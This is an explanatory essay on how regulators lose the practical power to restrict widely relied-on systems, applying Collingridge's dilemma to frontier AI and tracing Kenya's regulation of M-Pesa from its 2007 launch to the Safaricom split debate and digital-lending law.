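# What happens to oversight when an AI system becomes too embedded to restrict

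## What does it mean for a system to be too embedded to restrict?

An embedded system is a product or service that so many people, firms or public bodies rely on that withdrawing it would cause serious disruption. Payment networks, electricity grids and cars are examples. Embedding can take a power away from regulators without any change in the law. An agency may have full authority and good reason to stop a service, yet leave it running because stopping it would hurt more people than it would protect.

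Suppose a central bank learns that a mobile payment company keeps poor records of its customers' money. The company's licence allows the bank to suspend the company. But shops take most of their payments through the service, employers pay wages through it, and many customers have no bank account. If the bad records put one customer in a thousand at risk of a loss, and a suspension would leave every customer unable to buy food for a week, the bank will probably not suspend. The company's managers can predict this, so the threat of suspension puts much less pressure on them.

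A restriction is an order that stops, limits or suspends a system's use. Oversight is the broader power of a public body to inspect a system, set conditions on it, and limit or stop it. A central bank that reads the payment company's books and tells it to hold more cash in reserve is exercising oversight without restricting anything. An agency can keep inspecting a system for years after losing the practical ability to restrict it.

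The same gap between formal and usable power may open up with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, such as the newest ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, describes an organisation that keeps legal authority over an AI system and physical access to the machines, yet finds it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. On this view, the right to take a task back from the system is worth little if people can't do so in practice, for example because nobody remembers how to do the work.

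### Technical, economic and political obstacles

A system may be hard to stop for technical, economic or political reasons, and these call for different responses.

The technical obstacle is that other systems are built on top of the AI system, so removing it breaks them. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that people reach AI through search engines, web browsers, app stores and voice assistants, some of which contain AI themselves. An order to switch off a model could therefore also disable part of a search engine. Engineers can reduce this obstacle by preparing for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists independent fallback systems, staff who still have the old expertise, and tested transition procedures.

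Switching costs are the economic obstacle. According to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), they build up in firms that write software with AI as those firms fit their data, working methods and employees' skills to one supplier's models. Individuals face a smaller switching cost when they leave an assistant after years of conversation, because they lose its stored memory of them and have to start again. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) calls this cost psychological as well as functional. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites the economists' term "invest then harvest" for how suppliers can profit from lock-in, by spending money to win customers and making it back once those customers cannot easily leave.

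A product can become locked in without being the best one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attributes lock-in less to technical superiority than to coordination, sunk costs, organisational routine and sometimes accident, so heavy use is weak evidence that a system deserves to stay.

AI may not lock firms in very tightly. A firm that uses AI to write its own software keeps the code, and several providers offer models of comparable ability, so *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) rates this dependence as less binding than dependence on an ordinary software vendor. That seems right if a regulator's order applies to only one provider. Being able to switch helps much less if the order covers a kind of model that every provider sells, since it would cover the alternatives too.

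The political obstacle to restricting an embedded system is backlash from its users. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the option of restraining AI. Barnett expects the visible downsides of restraint to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life. People who value AI as an assistant or a companion may oppose restraint, though Barnett allows that job losses and misuse could turn opinion the other way. Investors may add to the pressure against restraint. *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, raised this question about the AI sector. The phrase comes from banking, where it describes a firm whose collapse would do so much damage that governments feel bound to prevent it. Such a firm has what political scientists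 call structural power, meaning that it has influence because others depend on it, whether or not it lobbies.

A long notice period helps with the technical obstacle, since engineers can use the time to build a replacement. A right to move one's data to a rival helps with the economic obstacle. Neither does much for a minister who faces several million angry users, and the notice period may even give those users and the company time to organise.

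### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The standard account of how regulators end up in this position comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what the effects are or will be, and they must be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and by the time the need is plain, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming". Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) treats this as much the same as the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to change more slowly than technology.

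*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today people know the bad effects, but cars are hard to change. Collingridge called the first situation the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn.

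Entrenchment, as he called it, comes between the two. Technologies adjust to one another until a change in one forces changes in many others. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives more weight to the groups with an interest in keeping the technology, which have formed around it by the time its risks are clear.

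A response can also come late when the risk is known and the technology is not yet entrenched, a possibility that the dilemma in its bare form leaves out. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures to detect a risk from failures to act on a known one. No agency was watching for anything like the Morris Worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released by accident in 1988 and that brought down 10% of the early internet in under a day. In contrast, scientists had debated gene editing of human embryos for years and broadly agreed that it was not yet safe or justified, but China made it a crime only after a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. Nobody depended on edited embryos at that point, so a criminal ban would have disrupted very little.

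### The remedy and its critics

Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Collingridge took error to be unavoidable, so he did not think better forecasting would resolve the dilemma. He worked instead on the other half of it, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is established. He advised preferring technologies and decisions that are "corrigible", meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, and that the mistake does only small damage that they can soon put right.

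*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) sets out practical details that most people who cite the dilemma leave out. Collingridge judged a decision partly by its "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves wrong. Where nobody can know that cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less money. He preferred many small units to a few large ones. He treated long lead times, heavy capital needs and reliance on specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build enough supply to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand rises and the forecast looks correct. A technology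 can become entrenched this way without anyone having compared it with the alternatives.

Collingridge admitted that corrigibility costs money, and Croy objects that developers cannot tell how much of it to buy. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could estimate the damage it would do or the cost of monitoring it. Croy would settle for keeping some correctable options among those under development and starting to monitor early. The objection is a good one against corrigibility as a universal rule, but it is weaker against keeping a fallback, because a regulator can often roughly estimate how bad an outage would be without knowing what might one day make a shutdown necessary.

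The main later criticism of Collingridge is about power. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but Genus and Stirling find that he never explains how to identify those people, involve them in the decision, or give them any weight against richer and better-placed interests. They also find the word "control" too mechanical, and they see a tension between his small, reversible steps and problems such as climate change that call for large and urgent ones. The criticism about power is the most serious one for embedded systems, because a service may be corrigible only for its owner. A company may be able to correct its service overnight with a software update, while the agency that wants the correction cannot make it happen.

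Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, similarly complains that lawyers treat the dilemma as technical when rivalry between states also produces it. Governments that write AI rules to get ahead of one another learn less from each other's experience and end up with weaker control. Collingridge had seen part of this, since he listed competition between nation-states, as well as between firms, among the things that narrow the available options.

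### Rules that arrive after adoption

The severity of the dilemma is partly a question of fact. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest statements suggest. Industrial democracies brought many harms under control after they had appeared. For example, millions of dirty cars were already on the road when regulators started to clean them up.

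Exhaust limits of that kind are a retrofit, a rule or design change that comes when a system is already in wide use. Lawmakers often soften a retrofit by grandfathering, which exempts products already on the market, permanently or for a period. For example, an exhaust limit may cover only new models and leave older cars unchanged. Sometimes a late rule does little more than confirm a fait accompli, a situation that lawmakers accept because reversing it would be too expensive or disruptive. M-Pesa, the Kenyan service that moves money by mobile phone, had millions of users before there was a law for it, so the law's drafters had to start from an existing service.

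The article's optimism has limits that matter for AI. Control caught up most reliably where people already understood how the harm came about, as with known pollutants from known fuels. Smog was a surprise when it was discovered in Los Angeles in the 1950s, so the car is partly a hard case. The article places AI in a more difficult group, technologies whose single name covers many different activities and whose risks depend heavily on how people choose to use them. Catching up late counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

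### How embedded is embedded?

Embeddedness is a matter of degree. Four measures of it are the system's number of users, its market share, the availability of substitutes, and the state's use of it.

European financial law includes some numerical measures of how much financial firms depend on a technology supplier. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), three EU supervisory authorities can designate a technology supplier to the financial sector as critical and then oversee it. The criteria, in a European Commission document, include the effect that the supplier's failure would have on the financial firms it serves. The detailed rules assess this partly by the share of financial firms of each type that use the supplier (Springlex, *Systemic impact of ICT third-party service providers*, a reprint of the rule). They also consider the share of firms for which no other supplier has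 the capacity to provide the same service for important functions (Advisera, *CDR 2024-1502 Article 5*). According to the Spanish markets regulator, CNMV (2025), the authorities applied the criteria by collecting the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, then assessing the suppliers together with national supervisors.

The capacity condition is easy to overlook, but a rival that can take only a tenth of a service's customers leaves the rest without a substitute. The availability of substitutes can also matter more than the number of users. A regulator might suspend a service with fifty million users if they could easily switch to an equally good one, but hesitate to suspend a service whose two million users have no alternative. Market share is a separate measure, since three million users are most of the adults in a small country but a tiny fraction of those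 in a large one.

DORA's tests concern financial firms, so government use has to be counted separately. If a government pays pensions or collects taxes through a service, a regulator who suspends the service also stops that work, and other ministries will object before the public does.

The measures can differ from one use of a system to another. A hospital may find a model easy to replace for drafting letters but very hard to replace in the software that runs its wards. The measures also do not yield a threshold. Barnett finds no clear "points of no return" in the loss of governments' ability to restrain AI, and warns that governments may recognise one only after passing it. But Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, compared with "almost impossible" for the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett's proposed regime would let people keep using existing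 models that are not themselves catastrophically dangerous, while governments prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power. This would spare users much of the disruption, because nobody yet depends on the models that those runs would produce.

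## How did M-Pesa reach millions of people before there was a law for it?

Safaricom, a Kenyan mobile operator, launched M-Pesa in March 2007, when Kenya had no law on payment services. Such a law took effect only in 2014, when the country had 26 million mobile money accounts. Even without a law, Kenya's central bank questioned Safaricom for about six months before the launch, and many of the terms it settled on later became law.

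### How the money moves

M-Pesa depends on agents, who are mostly small shopkeepers. Before serving anyone, an agent pays cash into a bank account that holds customers' money in trust, and receives the same amount of electronic value, called float, on a phone. When a customer brings in 1,000 shillings, the agent keeps the cash and sends 1,000 shillings of float to the customer's phone. The customer can then send it by text message to a relative in another town, who exchanges it for cash with an agent there. Leaving fees aside, the second agent then has 1,000 shillings less in cash and 1,000 more in float.

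None of these steps changes the total amount of electronic value, which should always equal the balance in the trust account. Safaricom checks daily that they match. *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (Muthiora 2015), a case study for the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, explains that a trustee independent of Safaricom controls the account. Safaricom therefore cannot spend the money, and its creditors cannot claim it if the company goes bankrupt. The bank holding the money could still fail, so the trustee spread it across several banks as the account grew.

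### Six months of questions

M-Pesa began as a test of whether people could receive and repay small loans by phone. Vodafone, the British mobile company that part-owns Safaricom, had a UK government aid grant for this. The pilot proved hard to fit to the lenders' own systems, so the team turned to helping people send money from the city to relatives in the countryside, which many Kenyans already did.

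The fullest account of what happened next is *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study published by the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and other policymakers. It was written in close collaboration with the Central Bank of Kenya, so it gives the regulator's side. Safaricom approached the central bank in August 2006. Officials from the supervision, legal, payments and research departments watched a demonstration and were concerned about whether the service was a form of banking, whether criminals could launder money through it, and what could go wrong with the technology. They asked for more information in September, and in December Safaricom sent a detailed plan for managing the risks.

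Consult Hyperion, a consultancy specialising in electronic payments, reviewed M-Pesa's technology. It tested the encryption on the phones' SIM cards, the security of the servers and the live backup, and it checked that the system could trace every transaction. M-Pesa passed every test. Consult Hyperion was not part of Safaricom, but it had developed the software it was reviewing.

The legal question mattered most, because Kenya's Banking Act reserved deposit-taking for licensed institutions. In January 2007 the central bank's own lawyers concluded that M-Pesa was not banking, on three grounds:

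- Customers exchanged cash for electronic value that stayed under their control, instead of handing it over for repayment on agreed terms. Since agents paid in advance, neither customers nor Safaricom took on credit risk.
- Safaricom could not lend out customers' money or use it to fund its business, so it did not do what a bank does when it turns deposits into loans.
- Safaricom would pay customers no interest and earn none on the float.

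The first ground is the least convincing, because a balance that a customer can turn back into cash at any agent looks much like a deposit repayable on demand. The banks later made roughly this complaint. The second is stronger, because lending puts a bank's depositors at risk. As a useful side effect, the opinion made M-Pesa's legality depend on its design, so Safaricom could not start lending out the pooled money without becoming an unlicensed bank.

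But if M-Pesa was not banking, the central bank had little clear power over it. The Central Bank of Kenya Act gave it a general duty to promote efficient payment systems, and nobody had tested whether that reached companies other than banks. Its managers decided that without clear authority they would not stand in the way of the launch. At first they meant only to tell Safaricom that a future payments law would apply to M-Pesa. Safaricom, with a large Vodafone investment at stake, pressed for something firmer. In February 2007 the acting governor issued a short "letter of no objection", which allowed the launch on four main conditions:

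- Safaricom had to protect customers against fraud, loss of money, loss of privacy and poor service.
- The system had to include adequate measures against money laundering.
- Safaricom had to keep proper records and give them to regulators in whatever format they required.
- M-Pesa had to obey existing laws on its dealings with agents and customers.

These are broad, and Muthiora is generous to call the letter a full set of prudential and market rules. The stricter controls were in the accompanying arrangements. From the start, caps limited the size of a payment, the total a customer could send in a day, and the balance a customer could hold. The balance cap was meant to discourage people from using M-Pesa as a bank account. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion puts the payment caps at 35,000 shillings (about $450) per payment and 50,000 shillings a day. Safaricom also sent the central bank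 monthly returns, including a report on money that had sat idle for more than 30 days.

The central bank examined M-Pesa even though no law covered it. Before the first public customer signed up, the bank had secured a separate trust for customers' money, limits on how much anyone could lose, a test of the system and a steady supply of data. It had very little statutory power. Its leverage was the letter, which Safaricom wanted badly and which the bank could credibly withhold because, in early 2007, a refusal would have disrupted nobody's daily life. The four conditions did not cover how to wind the service down if it went wrong.

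### The call for a freeze and the audit of 2008

In June 2007, when Safaricom filed its first returns, M-Pesa had 175,000 customers and 577 agents. It had 2.5 million active customers by May 2008 and 4.5 million by November. In less than two years it reached more people than all of Kenya's banks combined. Employers began to pay wages through it and schools began to collect fees, and Safaricom sought the central bank's approval before each extension of the service.

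M-Pesa carried about 63 million payments in 2008, not far behind the 78 million transactions at cash machines, but the M-Pesa payments were worth less than 1% of what passed through the banks' main settlement system. The central bank could reasonably conclude that M-Pesa posed little danger to the financial system. But the value of payments is a poor guide to how much a stoppage would hurt ordinary people, because a $25 transfer may be a family's food money.

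An article in the Kenyan newspaper *The Standard*, reprinted by the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, reports that banks asked the central bank to freeze the mobile operators' financial services because no law provided for compensating customers who lost money. That was a fair point, but the banks were also protecting their business. The rules barred them from taking deposits through agents, while Safaricom had more than 4,000. Some banks were paying to keep remote branches stocked with cash that M-Pesa agents came to collect. Zain, a rival mobile operator waiting for permission to launch its own service, complained that the central bank favoured Safaricom.

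M-Pesa was not frozen, but in December 2008 the acting finance minister, John Michuki, publicly ordered the central bank to audit it. "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well," he said. Safaricom's chief executive, Michael Joseph, publicly welcomed the audit. In a story that Muthiora retells, Joseph later recalled going to see Michuki to ask for a chance to explain the service before the minister made any decision that might shake confidence in it. When they discussed how Michuki paid the workers on his farm, Joseph used his phone to pay the foreman.

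In January 2009 the Treasury and the central bank announced that M-Pesa had passed review. They repeated that it was not banking and told the public that customers' money was in a trust. Much of the evidence was old, including the 2007 legal opinion, Consult Hyperion's review and a survey of 3,000 customers from the previous September, in which more than 80% were happy with the service. The central bank was largely assessing its own decision, with help from a consultancy that had built the product. The verdict may well have been right, but an independent auditor would have made it more persuasive.

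The episode did improve supervision. Officials had worried that people were using M-Pesa as a savings account, and 21% of customers in the survey said they stored money in it. An analysis of the accounts found that only about 60,000 of 4 million had been inactive for more than 30 days. The central bank made it routine to analyze accounts this way, track complaints, and compare M-Pesa's total value with that of the banks' settlement system.

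### From letters to a licence

The central bank had drafted a payments bill by 2008, but Parliament gave it low priority, and a version that reached the house lapsed when the session ended. Meanwhile, the central bank used its Safaricom letter as a template for other operators. By the end of 2010, Kenya had six mobile money services.

The central bank also tried to write general rules without waiting for Parliament, but their status is unclear. In February 2011 it launched a regulation on electronic retail transfers. Okoth, a reporter for *The Standard*, wrote that it took effect on 3 February and gave existing providers 12 months to comply. It would have required them to hold at least 10 million shillings of capital and deal with complaints within 60 days. But the article's photo caption calls the regulation a draft, and the payments bill it would rest on was still pending.

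The 2011 regulation was almost certainly a draft that never had legal force, as later documents also suggest. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulation for the Provision of Electronic Retail Transfers* (2013) covers the same subjects, this time under an Act of Parliament, and still has blanks where the renewal fees should be. In August 2014 GSMA wrote that, until that month, the providers' letters of no objection had set out their obligations. Kenya had 15.4 million mobile money customers when the central bank launched the 2011 regulation.

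Parliament did pass the National Payment System Act later that year. It received assent on 2 December 2011 but took effect only on 24 March 2014 (Kenya Law, *National Payment System Act*, 2011). The Act makes it a crime to run a payment service without the central bank's authorisation. Each authorisation lasts 12 months at a time, and the central bank can suspend or revoke it after 14 days' notice if the provider breaks the rules or acts against the public interest.

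Detailed rules followed in August 2014, when Kenya already had 26.2 million registered mobile money accounts and 59% of adults were active users. *The National Payment System Regulations, 2014* (Kenya Gazette, 2014) gave existing providers six months to comply. Most of the rules were easy for Safaricom to meet because they turned existing practice into law. Providers had to keep customers' money in a trust, could not lend it out, and had to send monthly reports. Muthiora notes that the central bank wanted to avoid disrupting existing providers, so it let mobile operators run mobile money as a division of the company, while many other countries require a separate company. Some rules were new to the market, including a ban on the exclusive agent contracts that Safaricom had used.

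M-Pesa was already established and hard to reverse when the law was drafted, but the central bank had shaped it before the launch, so the drafters were partly accepting terms they had set themselves.

The regulations also added the missing procedure for closing a provider down. If the central bank revokes an authorisation, the provider must stop all transfers immediately, and the central bank takes control of the business so that customers get their money back from the trust. This protects people's savings, but it doesn't keep wages and school fees moving, and by 2014 many Kenyans needed M-Pesa for that.

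The Central Bank of Kenya's *Directory of Authorized Payment Service Providers (PSPs)* (2026) lists 1 January 2016 as the date of Safaricom's first licence, almost nine years after M-Pesa launched. Several other entries also fall on 1 January, so the date may mark the start of a licensing year rather than the day of the decision, but M-Pesa still operated for most of a decade under a letter instead of a licence.

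### The argument for test-and-learn

Kenya's central bank took an approach that regulators call "test-and-learn," in which they let a new service start under light conditions and write formal rules once they know its effects. The bank had good reasons to do this. A national survey in 2006 had found that only 19% of Kenyans had a bank account and that 38% used no financial service of any kind, even an informal one. Banks were closing rural branches because the branches cost too much to run. Among people who sent money within Kenya, 58% had sent it with a relative or friend and 27% by bus or minibus, so most M-Pesa customers were not giving up a safer way to send money.

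Waiting for a law would have had drawbacks too. If the central bank had refused to let M-Pesa start without one, and Parliament had moved no faster, Kenyans would have waited until 2014. Parliament might have acted sooner under pressure from Safaricom, but it might also have seen no need for a law without millions of people already using the service. Officials would also have been writing rules for something they had never seen in operation. By the end of 2008, the central bank could check whether customers were treating M-Pesa as a savings account, which nobody could have known in 2006.

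*The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that the gamble succeeded. It estimates that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty. Because M-Pesa users tended to be richer than non-users to begin with, Suri and Jack instead compared households in the same locality by how many agents had opened within a kilometre of them between 2008 and 2010. They argue that agents spread haphazardly in those years, so households that gained many agents were otherwise much like the rest, and they support this with survey data from before M-Pesa could have had much effect.

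By 2014, each extra nearby agent was associated with about 1.2% more consumption per person, and about 3.1% more in households headed by women. Households headed by women that had gained six nearby agents were 9 percentage points less likely to be in extreme poverty than those that had gained none. Suri and Jack scaled up their results to the whole country to get the figure of 194,000.

Scaling the survey's results up to all of Kenya is open to question. The survey began with 3,000 households and had 1,608 by 2014, after the researchers dropped Nairobi and lost 35% of the households elsewhere. Gubbins (2017), in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, calls the work strong and careful, but points out that the sample was much more urban than Kenya and left out the poor and thinly populated north. The study also measures how close households were to agents, not whether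 they used them. When Suri and Jack looked at how much each household's consumption had changed since 2008, instead of its level in 2014, the average effect disappeared and only households headed by women gained. Gubbins suggests that part of the effect may be money moving to these households from better-off ones headed by men, which would still be a benefit, but not growth.

*Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, 2019) is much more hostile. Suri and Jack credit M-Pesa with helping 185,000 women move into business or retail work. Bateman and colleagues reply that many small Kenyan businesses fail within a year, that new traders take customers from existing ones, and that M-Pesa has made it dangerously easy to borrow and gamble. They also note that Suri and Jack's research received funding from Financial Sector Deepening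 Kenya, the trust that carried out the central bank's customer survey, and later from the Gates Foundation.

The point about failed businesses weakens the poverty estimate only a little, because the survey would still count the lower consumption of a household whose shop had closed by 2014, unless that household had dropped out. The point about lost customers is more serious. If a woman with several agents nearby opened a stall and took customers from a neighbour who had fewer nearby, the gap between the two households would grow even if the neighbourhood as a whole was no richer. There is good evidence that M-Pesa helped many households headed by women, but the figure of 194,000 is much less certain.

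Supporters of test-and-learn also point to countries that gave banks the leading role. In 2009, Nigeria's central bank issued a mobile payments framework that let banks and some other licensed companies run services but barred mobile operators from leading them. Uptake was slow. In the World Bank's 2014 Global Findex survey, about 2% of Nigerian adults had a mobile money account, compared with 58% of Kenyans. Some of that gap would probably have existed anyway, since Safaricom had a larger share of its market than any Nigerian operator and could reach most phone users by itself. The comparison is also better evidence about who should be allowed to offer mobile money than about when to write the rules. Nigeria wrote its rules early, and could have avoided the problem with a statute that admitted mobile operators from the start.

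## What could Kenya still change once M-Pesa was everywhere?

After most Kenyan adults had come to rely on M-Pesa, regulators could still change its prices and its dealings with rival services, though some of the changes took years. They ended its exclusive contracts with agents in 2014 and connected it to other mobile money services in 2018. They have had less success with Safaricom, the company behind it. The central bank has wanted to separate M-Pesa from Safaricom since at least 2022 but has not managed to. When Parliament passed a law on phone-based lending in 2021, it left out the loans that Safaricom and its partner banks offer through M-Pesa, which made up over 80% of the market.

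### Agents, prices and transfers between networks

Safaricom's contracts used to bar its agents from serving other mobile money companies, so rivals such as Airtel had to recruit other shopkeepers. The Competition Authority of Kenya ended this restriction through a settlement with Safaricom in 2014, seven years after M-Pesa's launch, and that year's payment regulations banned such contracts for everyone. Safaricom's response to the new competition benefited people who sent small amounts, but its rivals gained little. M-Pesa's market share was still as high as 98% in 2024, according to TechCabal's *If M-Pesa fails, Kenya’s financial system could wobble, central bank says*.

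By 2018 the same authority required mobile operators and banks to show customers the charge for a transaction on the phone's screen before they agreed to it, and people became better informed about the cost of credit. The rule was easy to add to a system already in use, since Safaricom only had to change what appeared on a screen, and it left every provider free to charge what it liked.

Interoperability, the ability of users of one service to deal with users of a rival on equal terms, was much harder to get. An Airtel customer who received money from an M-Pesa user could pay up to two and a half times as much to withdraw it as another M-Pesa user would. That gave people a reason to join M-Pesa even if they preferred Airtel. In 2011 officials raised the idea of connecting the networks, and the 2014 regulations made it compulsory. But Safaricom resisted, and transfers between networks began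 only in 2018. The seven-year delay helped Safaricom, because everyone who joined M-Pesa to avoid the extra charges made it more useful to the next person.

The central bank's payments strategy for 2022 to 2025 still listed full interoperability as a goal. In 2023 the head of Airtel's Kenyan business complained publicly that smartphone users could not send money to other networks through their app, though they now can.

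### The plan to separate M-Pesa from Safaricom

The central bank wants a split so that it can supervise M-Pesa. Its governor, Kamau Thugge, told reporters in December 2023 that the bank "must be able to oversight M-Pesa", The Standard reported. M-Pesa is a division of a phone company, and the central bank is only one of that company's several regulators. If M-Pesa were a separate firm, the bank could examine its accounts and managers directly, and losses in the phone business would be less likely to affect M-Pesa. The plan would partly undo the 2014 regulations, which let operators keep mobile money in-house.

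The central bank held talks with the operators in 2022, according to Capital Business' *Plans to split M-Pesa from Safaricom still on, CBK Governor Thugge confirms* (2023). Tax then became an obstacle. TechCabal's *South Africa’s Vodacom resists Kenyan push to split M-Pesa from Safaricom* reports that Governor Thugge has warned the split could leave Safaricom owing 75 billion shillings in tax. The state that wants the split also sets the tax, so it could remove this obstacle, but that would mean a special exemption for Kenya's most profitable company.

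Safaricom has softened its position but has not accepted a full split. Business Today reports that it began preparing a holding company with M-Pesa as one of the subsidiaries. But in November 2025 Vodacom, the South African group and Safaricom's largest shareholder, ruled out a separate stock market listing for M-Pesa, which had just brought in 44% of Safaricom's half-year revenue. WeeTracker's *Kenya’s Plan To Break Up Safaricom Advances Amid USD 2.4 B Deal* (2025) reports that in December the Treasury still wanted to divide Safaricom into three companies, subject to cabinet approval. When Safaricom presented its results for the year to March 2026, its chief executive, Peter Ndegwa, dismissed talk of a spin-off and said he expected further integration, according to TelcoTitans' *Safaricom shrugs off M-PESA carve-out talk*.

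Customers could keep paying each other while Safaricom separated M-Pesa from its other business, so their dependence on M-Pesa doesn't fully explain the delay. The Standard reports that Airtel Kenya, a much smaller provider, has already separated its mobile money business. The difficulty at Safaricom has more to do with M-Pesa's value to its owners, who include the Kenyan state.

In December 2025 the government asked Parliament to approve the sale of 15% of Safaricom to Vodacom, which would cut the state's holding from 35% to 20% and raise Vodacom's to 55%. The Treasury was trying to break up Safaricom while selling control of it to Vodacom, which opposed the breakup. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Report On Consideration Of Sessional Paper No. 3 Of 2025* (2026) recommended the sale on several conditions. Those in its summary include a five-year ban on redundancies caused by the deal and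 protection for dealers and agents, but not the separation of M-Pesa.

The sale gave the central bank some leverage. It must approve large changes in a payment company's ownership under Kenyan rules, and Safaricom applied for a "letter of no objection", the same kind of document that had let M-Pesa launch. Refusing would have blocked the share sale without interrupting payments. The bank asked about the new controlling shareholder, the safety of customers' money and whether decisions would still be made in Kenya. But Thugge also praised the deal, which he expected to bring the government about 244 billion shillings without new borrowing, and the National Assembly's account of his evidence doesn't mention a split.

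### The loans that the lending law left out

Safaricom and a Kenyan bank launched M-Shwari, the country's first digital loan, in 2012. A customer opens a bank account by phone, moves money in from M-Pesa and asks to borrow. Software scores the customer using records such as airtime purchases and M-Pesa payments, and the bank carries the loan on its books. Safaricom later added KCB M-Pesa, a similar service, and in 2019 it added an overdraft called Fuliza. With Fuliza, a customer who tries to pay with too little money in M-Pesa immediately gets an offer to borrow the difference.

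These loans are often for only about $10, but many people have struggled to repay them. In 2019 Kenyans were behind on 2.2 million digital loans, half of them for less than $10. In a survey that year, 51% of respondents reported selling possessions, borrowing again or spending less on food to pay off a loan. Some smaller lenders tried to shame borrowers into paying by phoning their friends and relatives.

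Researchers carried out 31 interviews, mostly between 2021 and 2023, to find out how Kenya regulated this market and why the law took the form it did. They spoke to people from banks, regulators, aid donors, industry bodies and consultancies, and checked these accounts against legislation, press reports and market data.

The law, an amendment to the Central Bank of Kenya Act, went to Parliament in April 2021 and passed that December. It required lenders that took no deposits, such as the apps Tala and Branch, to get a licence from the central bank. By March 2024 the bank had approved 51 of 480 applications, and the other applicants could keep lending while they waited. The law had some effect. Several lenders with a bad record on personal data left the market, and Google now lists a Kenyan loan app only if the lender has applied for a licence.

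But the amendment added no new duties for M-Shwari, KCB M-Pesa or Fuliza, because they were backed by banks that already had licences. Bank supervision, though, is mainly about whether a bank can repay its depositors, and it does much less for borrowers who are paying too much.

Lawmakers had some reason to start with the small lenders, which tended to charge more. Estimates for 2021 put the annual cost of a loan at 180% from Tala or Branch and 442% from KopaCash, compared with 91% from M-Shwari and 49% from KCB M-Pesa. Still, 91% is a lot for a bank loan, and most of the borrowing was on the M-Pesa menu. Lawmakers could have known this from a market inquiry the Competition Authority published in March 2021, which found that a few regulated banks did the vast majority of digital lending, most noticeably through the three products on that menu.

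### Influence without lobbying

The researchers attribute the omission largely to the structural power of Safaricom and its partner banks. Political scientists distinguish this from instrumental power, which a firm uses when it lobbies, funds campaigns or commissions reports.

Kenyan officials had their own reasons not to harm Safaricom. The company pays up to a tenth of the country's corporate tax. The state uses M-Pesa to collect fees for online public services and to pay cash benefits, which came to about 700 million shillings in January 2024. President William Ruto's government also used it for the Hustler Fund, a public loan scheme. Many members of Kenya's elite own shares in Safaricom or the banks. A minister considering a rule that would cut M-Pesa's income can work out the cost to the government without hearing from Safaricom.

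The researchers' best evidence comes from comparing who lobbied over the 2021 law. They found no sign of open lobbying by Safaricom or the banks. Parliament did not adopt Safaricom's few formal suggestions, such as clarifying whether the bill covered savings co-operatives. The small lenders' association campaigned hardest. It commissioned a study from PwC and got Parliament to drop a minimum capital requirement. Its members still ended up needing licences, while the largest lenders faced no new rules despite doing almost no lobbying.

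This evidence can't rule out private lobbying. The published list of interviewees includes one manager at a large bank, one at a Kenyan regulator and one former government policymaker, but nobody identified as working for Safaricom. Safaricom has also sometimes fought publicly. It opposed interoperability, and after Parliament capped interest rates in 2016, Safaricom and its partner bank persuaded a court that the cap did not apply to M-Shwari because it charged "fees" rather than interest.

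The researchers also consider whether the law was weak because the central bank lacked staff. A staff shortage would account for the slow licensing, but it doesn't explain the omission well. Rules for three products from banks that the central bank already supervised would have covered most of the market, probably with less work than vetting 480 applicants.

Institutional habit is a stronger alternative explanation. The central bank was used to protecting deposits, and it saw unlicensed lenders as the gap in its authority. Its deputy governor said in 2020 that lenders outside its remit were behind the predatory lending, and newspapers wrote about "rogue" foreign apps. A regulator with this habit could have written much the same law even if Safaricom had no special influence, though the researchers may be right that Safaricom and the banks escaped blame partly because Kenyans admire them.

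Ideology may also have influenced the law, since successive governments have wanted to make Nairobi a financial hub and have seen small loans as a way out of poverty. The researchers treat this as a second cause that worked alongside structural power. A general faith in markets would, on its own, predict light rules for everyone, but Parliament had just put hundreds of small lenders under a licensing system. A particular pride in M-Pesa would fit the facts better, but it is very hard to distinguish from structural power in a study of one country. The evidence makes it likely that Kenya's dependence on Safaricom influenced the law, but does not show that the law would have been tougher without that dependence.

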